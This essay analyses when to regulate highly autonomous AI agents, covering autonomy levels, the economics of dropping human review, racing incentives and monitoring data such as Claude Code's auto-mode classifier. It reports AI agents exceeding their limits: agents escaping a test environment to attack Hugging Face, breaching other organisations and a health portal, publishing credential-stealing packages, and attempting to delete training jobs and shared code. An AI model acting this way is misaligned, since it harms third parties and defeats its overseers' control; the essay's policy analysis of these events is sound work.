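# When to regulate highly autonomous AI agents under commercial pressure to automate further

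## What highly autonomous AI agents are and why the timing of rules is disputed

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases. A system that drafts a reply to a supplier, sends it, waits for the answer and then pays the bill is an agent, while a chatbot that only drafts the reply is not. Companies now use agents to write software and run parts of their business, and because human attention costs money, they have a reason to supervise agents less and less. Much of the argument about regulating this is about timing. Rules written today may aim at the wrong thing, but if legislators wait a few years, firms may have rebuilt themselves around unsupervised agents and be unable to go back easily.

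Definitions of AI agents differ on whether limited human oversight is a defining feature. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as systems that pursue complex goals over time "with only limited or intermittent human oversight". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) leaves oversight out and defines an agent as software, containing one or more AI models, that takes actions within some environment. The broader definition suits a statute better because, if weak oversight were part of the definition, a firm could escape the law by adding an employee who approves every action without checking it.

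How much oversight an agent gets is a separate question. Human review means that a person checks an agent's action or result and has the power to stop or change it. A manager who reads last week's payment log is not doing human review in this sense, because they can no longer stop the payments. A highly autonomous agent completes long or consequential tasks without a person approving its individual actions.

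### One invoice at five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy by the role that remains for the user. Their example is a research report on the economics of generative AI, but the roles carry over fairly easily to an accounts department. To pay a supplier's invoice, somebody has to read it, match it to the purchase order and the delivery, resolve any mismatch, release the money and record the payment.

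| Role of the person | What happens to the invoice | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The clerk does the job and calls on the agent for single steps, such as extracting the amount due | Everything; the agent acts only on command |
| 2. Collaborator | Clerk and agent split the work: the agent matches invoices to orders while the clerk chases a missing delivery | Edit the plan and take over any step at any time |
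| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and runs the process, and asks the clerk for judgement, for instance on a supplier's unexpected price rise | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, often without a way to take over directly |
| 4. Approver | The agent does the whole job and stops only when it is stuck or reaches an action on the clerk's list, such as a payment above $10,000 | Approve or refuse, and supply missing passwords |
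| 5. Observer | The agent pays, and finds its own way around obstacles | Read the log, or switch the agent off entirely |

Up to level 3, a person shapes the work as it happens. At level 4, the person sees only what the agent submits for approval. Feng and colleagues warn that people may approve requests without reading them, and that an agent may fail to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. Level 5 agents are highly autonomous by definition, and so is a level 4 agent whose approval list omits consequential actions.

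The names of the levels can mislead, because *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, includes a rival scale on which "consultant" describes the AI rather than the person. An AI consultant on that scale acts only when a human invokes it, which puts it close to Feng and colleagues' level 1. A legislator who borrowed the word without its definition could permit roughly the opposite of what they intended. Scales of this kind can still work in law. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels to sort agents by risk, cites the engineering standard for levels of driving automation as one that regulators and industry already build on.

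### What agents do without review in late 2026

Companies are already testing and selling agents that pay invoices. In October 2026 the card network Visa and two billing companies, BILL and Billtrust, announced a pilot in which BILL's agent starts and completes business payments "without the need for human authentication", in the words of Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026). The agent pays invoices the buyer has already approved (Bramwell, 2026, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*), so it is not as close to level 5 as that description suggests. Nobody checks again when the money is sent. A product that the finance company Payouts.com launched in July is closer to level 4. Its agents match invoices to purchase orders, make payments, and ask for human input when a decision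 falls outside preset limits (Bacudo, 2026, *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations*).

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, do some work without being asked. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes the company's launch material, which says that when its user is busy elsewhere, a dot "looks for ways to help in the background" by reading the apps the user has connected. Nobody approves each step of this work, but the dot uses read-only tools. Purchases through OpenAI's Wallet feature, however, need the user's approval, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), and an early tester's dot that found a forgotten invoice sent it only after he agreed.

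A single product can be at level 5 for reading and level 4 for making payments. Rules about kinds of action would therefore fit better than a law that assigns one level to a whole product, as the driving scale tends to do for a vehicle's automation system.

### Why a rule can limit autonomy and leave capability alone

A system's capability is what it can do, while its autonomy is what its developer (the company that builds it) and its deployer (the organisation that puts it to work) let it do without review. Feng and colleagues hold the model, tools and environment constant across all five levels of autonomy to show that it is a design decision. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a program that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

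Lawmakers can require a person's approval before an agent takes specified kinds of action, such as making large payments, without making any model weaker. Debates about "stopping AI" tend to miss this option. Feng and colleagues propose a more general measure, an "autonomy certificate" that caps an agent's level of autonomy. The developer would give an outside body a working agent and evidence that it operates at the stated level and no higher. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new setting.

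The separation is less clean in practice. Feng and colleagues concede that a level 4 agent is about as risky as a level 5 agent if it needs only one easy click to take a risky action. Their proposed test of autonomy has a related problem. Evaluators first run the agent alone, add human help only if it fails, and assign a level based on the least help it needed. This works for an agent that stops until somebody answers, but an agent that normally consults its user and carries on when nobody replies would score as level 5, no matter how its deployer runs it.

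Better models also make limits on autonomy harder to justify financially. When an agent makes a mistake in one invoice out of twenty, a reviewer catches enough mistakes to justify their salary. When it makes a mistake in one out of five thousand, reviewing each invoice costs the same but catches far fewer mistakes, and the firm will want to drop the review. The law can treat capability and autonomy separately, but growth in capability pushes firms toward more autonomy.

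### Agents for customers and agents inside AI companies

Most of the examples so far involve agents that work for customers. When such an agent pays the wrong account, the customer or the supplier finds out and can complain, sue or change provider.

AI companies also use agents for their own work, which makes them both developer and deployer. At OpenAI, according to launch material that Reynar quotes, dots start investigating as soon as a bug report appears in Slack, the office messaging service. Fixing bugs is ordinary software maintenance, but companies can also use agents to design experiments and train models. This use of agents to improve AI models is called automated AI research. In its full form, known as recursive self-improvement, AI systems build their successors.

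A rule that applies when a product is sold or released can miss research agents entirely, because the company may never sell them. Outsiders also see little of what these agents do. Their output is a more capable model, so a mistake in regulating them could affect later systems, whereas an invoice agent's mistaken payment mostly affects one set of accounts. Someone could reasonably want early rules for research agents and late rules for invoice agents, or the reverse.

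### Collingridge's dilemma

The standard statement of the timing problem comes from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs the argument from two conditions. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know that the harms exist or are coming, and must be able to change the technology. Collingridge claims that the two conditions seldom hold together. Early on, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". His example is the car. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could foresee leaded petrol or smog. Seventy years later everyone could see the damage, but cities, jobs and fuel supply all depended on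 the car as it was.

The later half of the problem comes from entrenchment, which makes a practice harder to change once firms, staff and customers depend on it. Entrenchment grows because technologies interlock, so changing one means changing many others. Competition makes it worse. Discussing Collingridge's book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling note that rivals come to compete over perfecting one design and stop looking at alternatives.

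Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake shows up quickly and costs little to undo. He did not conclude that either early or late control is right. Croy objects that keeping a technology correctable costs money, and nobody can say how much is worth spending without some estimate of how bad the errors will be, which Collingridge says is unavailable at the start. Croy's solution is that foresight comes in degrees. For example, the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. This seems right, and it applies to agents. An agent that handles invoices does an old job, and accountants know very well how that job goes wrong.

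The historical record is also evidence against an absolute version of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering some forty years of mainly environmental and safety regulation, finds the tension real but often manageable. Regulators did well where the mechanism of harm was familiar, even if the technology was new, and where operators could build precaution into equipment and routine, as in civil aviation. They struggled where harm depended on how people responded to an innovation, and where the technology's capabilities were "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined". Duplicate payments are a familiar kind of harm, but a general-purpose agent with a browser and plugins for thousands of apps looks much more like the diffuse, weakly defined technologies that regulators struggled with.

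### Why agents sharpen both sides of the dilemma

Agents are harder to predict because their behaviour depends so much on where they work. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version, with improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. These were 2025 models, so their mistakes are poor evidence of what agents can manage now. The more lasting finding is that success in one office did not predict the result in another.

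That is a problem for laws that classify a system before anyone uses it. The main example is the European Union's AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that its drafters tacitly assumed systems with clear boundaries and stable risks, and that this assumption does not hold for agents, which adapt their behaviour over long sequences of actions. Most agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system, but they do not necessarily count as high-risk, the category to which most of the Act's duties apply.

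The invoice pilot shows an early stage of entrenchment, which makes later control harder. Billtrust verifies BILL's agent before letting it into a supplier's payment portal, and Visa supplies the payment credentials, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026). If a legislator later required a person to authenticate each payment, Billtrust, BILL, Visa, the supplier and the buyer would probably all have to change their systems. The buyer may also have removed its own safeguards. Firms traditionally have one employee order goods, another approve the bill and another pay it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing and payments can combine those separate controls under one identity. Restoring them would mean hiring and retraining people. Entrenchment has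 not gone far yet in payments. In a survey of 2,474 small and mid-size businesses that PYMNTS reports, 31% wanted AI from their financial institution to track expenses and bills, and only 21% wanted it to pay them.

The speed of deployment may matter more than either of these. OpenAI launched Dots for its Pro subscribers on 29 September 2026 and extended them to its Plus plan nine weeks later, on 2 December. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems will now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Collingridge described an early period of ignorance followed, often decades later, by a period of rigidity. With agents, these periods could overlap, so that a practice becomes hard to reverse while its effects are still poorly understood.

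Both sides can cite the AI Act's history, and I find it hard to fault either argument. People who favour waiting can say that legislators wrote the law before agents were in wide use and misjudged them, which counts against writing detailed rules early. People who favour acting early can reply that a process this slow has to begin before the evidence is complete.

### The decisions a lawmaker faces

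"Should we regulate agents now?" bundles together several choices that a lawmaker can make separately.

- **Whether to act at all.** Contract, agency and tort law already apply when an agent pays the wrong account. New rules are worth having only if liability after the event is too weak or comes too late.
- **When.** A rule can start at once, on a fixed date, or on a trigger, meaning a measurable event, fixed in advance, that brings the rule into force or tightens it.
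- **What to limit.** The candidates include the level of autonomy, particular actions such as large payments, and the pace at which AI companies increase capability.
- **For whom.** Duties can fall on developers or deployers, and on agents that serve customers, agents that do AI research, or both.
- **For how long.** Rules entrench too, once firms have built compliance departments around them. An expiry date applies Collingridge's advice about correctable decisions to the law itself.

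When to regulate depends partly on what a rule limits and for how long. An approval requirement for large payments that expires after two years needs much less evidence to support it than a permanent ban on level 5 agents, so it could be justified earlier.

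## Measuring the commercial pressure to remove human review

Lawmakers who postpone rules on AI agents are relying on firms to keep enough human review in the meantime. Firms have good reason to drop some reviews, because many cost more than they save. The harm comes when a review would prevent losses greater than its cost, but the firm still saves money by dropping it because others bear most of those losses.

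### What a three-minute check costs

In a hypothetical firm, an agent uses $0.50 of computing to match and pay an invoice. A clerk who costs the firm $60 an hour spends three minutes checking the payment before it goes out, which adds $3. Review is then 86% of the $3.50 total cost. If the agent's cost falls tenfold, to $0.05, review is 98% of the total, and a manager looking for savings has almost nothing else to cut.

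That percentage does not settle whether the check is worth making, because the check costs $3 in both cases. Suppose the agent gets 1% of payments wrong and the clerk catches 60% of the errors. Each check then has a 0.6% chance of catching an error, so it pays for itself only if an error costs more than $500. In symbols, a check pays when

*p × d × L > c*

where *p* is the error rate, *d* the share of errors the reviewer catches, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of the check.

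Now suppose the firm bears only a fifth of the loss, and its suppliers and customers bear the rest. The firm gains a fifth as much from each error it catches, so it keeps the check only if an error costs more than $2,500.

Over-automation does harm when an error costs between $500 and $2,500. Below $500, the check costs more than it saves. Above $2,500, the firm keeps the check out of self-interest. Suppose an error costs $1,500 and the firm pays 10,000 invoices a month. Checking them all costs $30,000 and prevents 60 errors worth $90,000, but the firm receives only $18,000 of that saving, so it drops the check. The firm then gains $12,000 a month, while its suppliers and customers lose $72,000.

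Both limits rise as agents make fewer errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, the check is worth making for errors above $5,000, but the firm keeps it only above $25,000. Leaving $15,000 errors unchecked then does as much damage on average as leaving $1,500 errors unchecked did before, but the accidents are larger and rarer, so they are harder to spot in a year's data.

Besides costing wages, human review slows the agent down, which adds to the pressure to remove it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally needed its user's approval for every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) points out that users who have to give these approvals cannot start a large task and walk away. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), also written for Anthropic, says that oversight "becomes the bottleneck" once agents run for hours or several run at once.

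For agents that do AI research, the delay from human review probably creates much more pressure to remove it than reviewers' wages do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. A full-time reviewer at $60 an hour would add about 2% to that, so an AI company that drops review mostly gains speed.

### How competition adds to the pressure

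A firm with no rivals would drop only the human checks that cost more than they save. A firm with rivals also risks losing business to a competitor that handles an invoice for $0.50 when it spends $3.50 itself, especially if customers cannot tell which firm checks its agent's work.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this kind of pressure, in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* ("enmity") is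 how much a team minds losing.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team gains by changing its own safety level. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*. Winning is worth *s × e* more than losing, so the cut gains the team *εse/μ*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε/n*. The two balance when

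*s = μ / (e × n)*

or at complete safety, if the formula gives 1 or more.

When *μ* (how much skill counts relative to cutting corners) and *e* (enmity) are both 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to 60% for five teams and to zero for two. Raising *μ* also reduces the risk. Surprisingly, information increases it. If the two teams in the first case learn their own capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but lowers it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then unlikely to be a weak team taking extreme risks.

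The model assumes one race with one winner and a disaster that hurts everyone equally, and it leaves out customers, insurers and regulators. It fits the market for invoice agents poorly, because companies can share that market for years and a wrong payment harms only a few people. It fits the race to build the most capable AI model better, although that race has also had several leaders so far.

The model is too optimistic in assuming that teams bear all the harm from any disaster they cause. The firm in the invoice example pays for only a fifth of the harm it does. But the model's teams still cut safety, so making firms pay for all the harm they do would fix the invoice problem but would not end a race in which the winner takes everything.

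At least one participant in the real race, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, describes it in similar terms, warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic pledged to admit outside evaluators unilaterally but wants limits on the speed of progress to apply to the whole industry. A team in the model would reason the same way, though a leading company could also profit from limits on its rivals.

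### How often people let agents act unapproved

Most of the evidence on what people do in practice comes from coding, because software developers were the first to use agents heavily. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users were still watching, since they interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

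Unattended running time also rose, but only for the longest turns. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January as the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that people were handing over work that existing models could already do. Anthropic calls this unused capacity a "deployment overhang". Autonomy can therefore rise quickly without any new model, because somebody changes a setting.

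Anthropic released "auto mode" as a preview on 24 March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans on 14 August. In this mode, a second AI system checks each action that could do real damage and blocks those that look dangerous. The user hears about a block only if the agent gets stuck or needs permission. In late October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps.

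Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that human approval had already become a formality. It reports that users approved 97% of requests and that 25% of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so putting a tester behind the automated check would have added very little.

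The clerk's 60% catch rate looks generous compared with 13.6%. At the lower rate, a three-minute check is worth making only if an error costs more than about $2,200. A firm that bears a fifth of the loss would drop the check if an error costs less than about $11,000.

This result deserves some caution because the testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and because Anthropic sells a product that is more useful when nobody has to watch it. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that people stop reading approval requests, but his *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) asks for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims and notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on real mistakes, in which auto mode did less well, missing 17% of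 52 cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

People seem to pay attention when they have something to judge. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. Some firms have moved review to the end of the job instead of abolishing it. At the robotics company Nuro, agents run overnight and engineers review the finished code in the morning. This is still human review, because the engineers can reject the code.

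The averages outside Claude Code are more reassuring. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and estimated that 73% had a person involved in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible. But 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 actions, and human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Claude classified the actions without access to any later checks in customers' own systems. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, so the averages are weak evidence about finance or medicine.

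### How much work agents can finish alone

Firms can only stop reviewing work that agents do reasonably well. The usual measure of this is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an agent completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) estimates the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and reports that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling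 time has fallen to 3.6 months.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. The horizon therefore doesn't show how long a firm can leave an agent alone. Most firms would also want to check the work of an agent that fails half the time.

The trend in time horizons is also more certain than their level. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. This changed doubling times by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves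 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A rule based on a specific number of hours would have all of these problems.

Results on real work are much lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports that the estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives estimates 33 and 41 times higher. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. METR asked models to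 design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

OpenAI estimates that its agents are quickly getting better at completing real research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. If firms follow the success rates, they will withdraw people from some kinds of work long before others, so there will be no single date when agents no longer need review.

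### How widely people use agents, and what developers disclose

OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported in June 2026 that its coding agent, Codex, had more than 5 million weekly users, over six times as many as in February. About a fifth were knowledge workers rather than developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10% of Codex users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year. A person running three agents on tasks of that size cannot check every step. These figures come from OpenAI itself, as *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) points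 out, and the company has an interest in showing rapid growth.

Consumer agents are following the same path, as the rapid extension of Dots showed. Anthropic's October change also brought auto mode to people who use its apps for things other than coding. But growth in users is weak evidence that human review is declining, because a dot that still asks before each purchase adds to the number of users without reducing review.

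Outsiders would need to know how each product handles approval, but developers publish little about safety in general. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents, 24 of which had launched or gained major new agent features in 2024 or 2025. It looked for 240 pieces of safety information across these products and found nothing public for 135. Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than just the model inside it. The index leaves out agents that companies use only internally, so it does not cover automated AI research.

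### What makes firms keep their reviewers

Liability is the most direct way to counter the pressure to remove human review, because it raises the share of the loss that a firm bears. In the invoice example, a firm that bears half the loss keeps checking invoices above $1,000, instead of only those above $2,500. A firm that bears all of the loss drops only the checks that are not worth making. In practice, liability works only if a victim notices the error, traces it and finds a defendant who can pay. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes how an agent that nobody can trace to an owner could escape tax and undercut competitors that pay it. Such an agent could escape damages in the same way, so liability could favour the firms that are hardest to find.

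Insurance can either weaken or strengthen a firm's incentive to keep human review. If the premium is the same whether or not anyone checks payments, an insured firm has less reason to pay a clerk than an uninsured one. If the insurer charges more for unreviewed payments, or refuses to cover them, the firm faces a cost for dropping review before anything has gone wrong. To set that price, insurers need data on past losses, and there is little for a practice that is only a few months old.

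Customers can also slow the removal of human review. The small businesses in the PYMNTS survey were less keen on AI that pays bills than on AI that tracks them, and Anthropic gave its enterprise customers extra time before making auto mode their default. Customers can have this effect when they know how a vendor uses its agents. Third parties, such as a supplier waiting for a payment, have no say in the buyer's settings.

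Expensive failures and near misses also make firms more careful, but they will not necessarily bring human review back, particularly once former reviewers have lost the skill. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of the company's computing system and to delete training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Auto mode stopped it. The company had earlier logged agents deleting shared code and trying to alter a live database. It responded to such mistakes by building a better automated check rather than adding human reviewers, which may well have been the right decision for code.

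Fagan gives a more general reason to expect some human review to remain. Company owners give managers discretion because events keep happening that their instructions don't cover, and no corporation has yet operated without managerial discretion. That reason no longer applies once a decision becomes fully computable. Decisions about routine invoices are close to fully computable, but decisions about a dispute with an important supplier are not.

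These forces are strongest where losses are large and easy to trace, which is where firms already have the most reason to keep their reviewers. They are weaker where medium-sized losses are spread over many people outside the firm, which is where most over-automation is likely to occur.

### Indicators an official should track

Averages leave out most of what matters here, as the steady 45-second median shows. An official should ask for figures broken down by type of action, and for the extremes as well as the averages.

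| Indicator | Why it is useful | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of irreversible actions taken without human review | Measures exposure to harm directly | Developers' and deployers' logs |
| Default approval settings, and when they change | One change can affect millions of users at once | Product announcements |
| Share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch | Separates real review from clicking "approve" | Tests by an independent body |
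| Longest unattended runs, and agents per supervisor | Shows where practice is heading before the median moves | Developers' logs |
| Share of real tasks finished without intervention | Suggests which work will lose its reviewers next | Company studies such as OpenAI's |
| Cost of a check, cost of an error, and the firm's share of the loss | Locates the gap in which firms drop worthwhile checks | Deployers' accounts, insurers' claims and prices |

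METR's time horizon should rank lower on the list. It gives early warning of what agents will be able to do, but firms can remove human review even when the time horizon hasn't changed, as they did in the summer of 2026.

Most current figures come from companies that sell agents, and those companies chose which figures to publish. Nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so an official could learn a good deal by requiring the same data from those three companies. But they cannot see everything their customers do, so deployers would have to supply the rest.

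In the race model, the danger grows when teams learn how capable they and their rivals are, so it may be better to keep comparisons of unreleased research systems confidential. The model gives no reason to withhold information about how firms review their agents' work, and publishing it would let customers and insurers favour firms that review properly.

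## Testing the case for waiting

Most advocates of waiting accept that AI could do serious harm. They argue that lawmakers who act before anyone understands the harm will probably regulate the wrong thing, and that there will still be time to write a better law once there is evidence. In 2024 the policy writer Dean Ball set out the conditions that would have to hold for lawmakers not to have that time. These conditions became testable in 2026, when agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

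### What early rules can get wrong

In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, written for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball argued against SB 1047, a California bill that never became law. The bill aimed to stop the most powerful models from causing catastrophes, such as an attack that does $500 million in damage. Ball pointed out that it covered no model then available to the public. He argued that if dangerous models did appear, legislators could write a law that fitted the actual danger. That law would probably be federal, which he preferred to a state law. He also disliked the precedent of regulating a new technology on almost pure speculation.

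Anton Leicht's *A Moving Target* shows how hard it is to decide what an AI law should regulate. The drafters of the EU's AI Act began with rules for finished products, then added thresholds for the amount of computing used in training when general-purpose models arrived. Developers later found that models also improve when they work longer on each question, which made training compute a poorer guide to what a model can do. SB 1047 also relied on such thresholds. Leicht admitted in 2025 that he could not tell whether a comprehensive law should regulate models, products or companies.

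A badly aimed law would matter less if legislators could easily replace it, but Ball doubts that they can. "Regulation invites path dependency", he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025. His example was open models, which anyone can download and run. These models might keep a few AI companies from becoming too powerful, in which case a safety rule that discouraged open models would do lasting damage. Or they might turn out to be terrible. Ball argued that because nobody knows yet, lawmakers should take only small steps.

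Early rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors, which have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of compliance. Even a voluntary review could have this effect. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) quotes the law and economics scholar Kristian Stout, who warns that federal testing of new models could favour incumbents and slow innovation.

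Finally, rules can prevent cheap and useful failures. If a person had approved every sale by Anthropic's vending machine, the machine would have lost less money, but researchers would have learned less.

### Ball's three conditions

The usual reply to Ball is that by the time the evidence is in, it will be too late. He answers that this is true only if three things happen together:

1. Models leap from doing hardly any harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
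2. Nobody controls those models properly. Either they are open from the start, or the developers of closed models (which run only on the company's own servers) control them poorly, or open developers soon copy them, or a malicious group builds its own.
3. Policymakers remain indifferent while all this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the leap the most believable of the three, because the damage from a cyberattack depends on the value of the target as well as the attacker's skill. He thought poor control unlikely at closed developers, since they can see what their customers do and cut off abusers. He rejected the idea that governments would be indifferent. American governments had taken control of much of daily life within weeks during the pandemic, and he noted that federal law would let the government seize an AI company.

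The argument is sound for catastrophes, since there is time to act if any one of Ball's three conditions is false, but it doesn't cover other harms. A firm that stops checking $1,500 invoices because its suppliers bear most of the loss causes harm without any leap in AI capability, and the government may not notice. Restoring human review also becomes more expensive each year that firms do without it. For agents that serve customers, waiting could therefore be a mistake even if all three conditions are false. The conditions are a better test for the most capable models, including those that AI companies use internally.

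### What the agents did in 2026

In July OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face dates the attack to 9–13 July and says most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR later investigated and found that about 700 agents took part over six days.

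Enough of the actions succeeded to do real harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests. MINT Lab's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) explains that a third party's test environment had connected the models to the internet by mistake. Meta reported a similar breach soon afterwards.

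OpenAI's agents had already caused at least three incidents that the public had not heard about. In May they flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. From mid-May they made more than 15,000 edits (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*) to a German coding wiki. In June an agent breached an Australian government health portal.

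Hugging Face announced the July attack on the 16th without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI took ten days to say that its models were responsible, Tom's Hardware reports. The Australian government learned of the June breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The wiki incident became public that same month because independent researchers found it. OpenAI had known about it for weeks but chose not to publish it because, it said, the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

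### Was there a leap?

So far the harm has increased in steps. Unwanted packages and wiki edits came in May, and the intrusion into production servers came in July, some weeks after warning signs appeared inside OpenAI. Nobody has reported deaths, or losses anywhere near $500 million. On this evidence, Ball's first condition is false, and lawmakers do get a warning before a catastrophe.

They should not rely on it too heavily, partly because the agents' aim may be the only reason the damage was small. A co-founder of Hugging Face told the *Wall Street Journal* that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets, not looking for anything a criminal could sell. An agent with the same access and a different aim could have done much more damage.

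The public also learned of the warnings in the wrong order. The attack on Hugging Face was reported in July and the earlier, milder wiki incident in September, so what had been a gradual escalation inside OpenAI looked like a leap from outside. Lawmakers who wait for evidence depend on companies to hand it over promptly. Waiting therefore requires at least one early rule, a duty to report incidents.

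### Did developers control their models?

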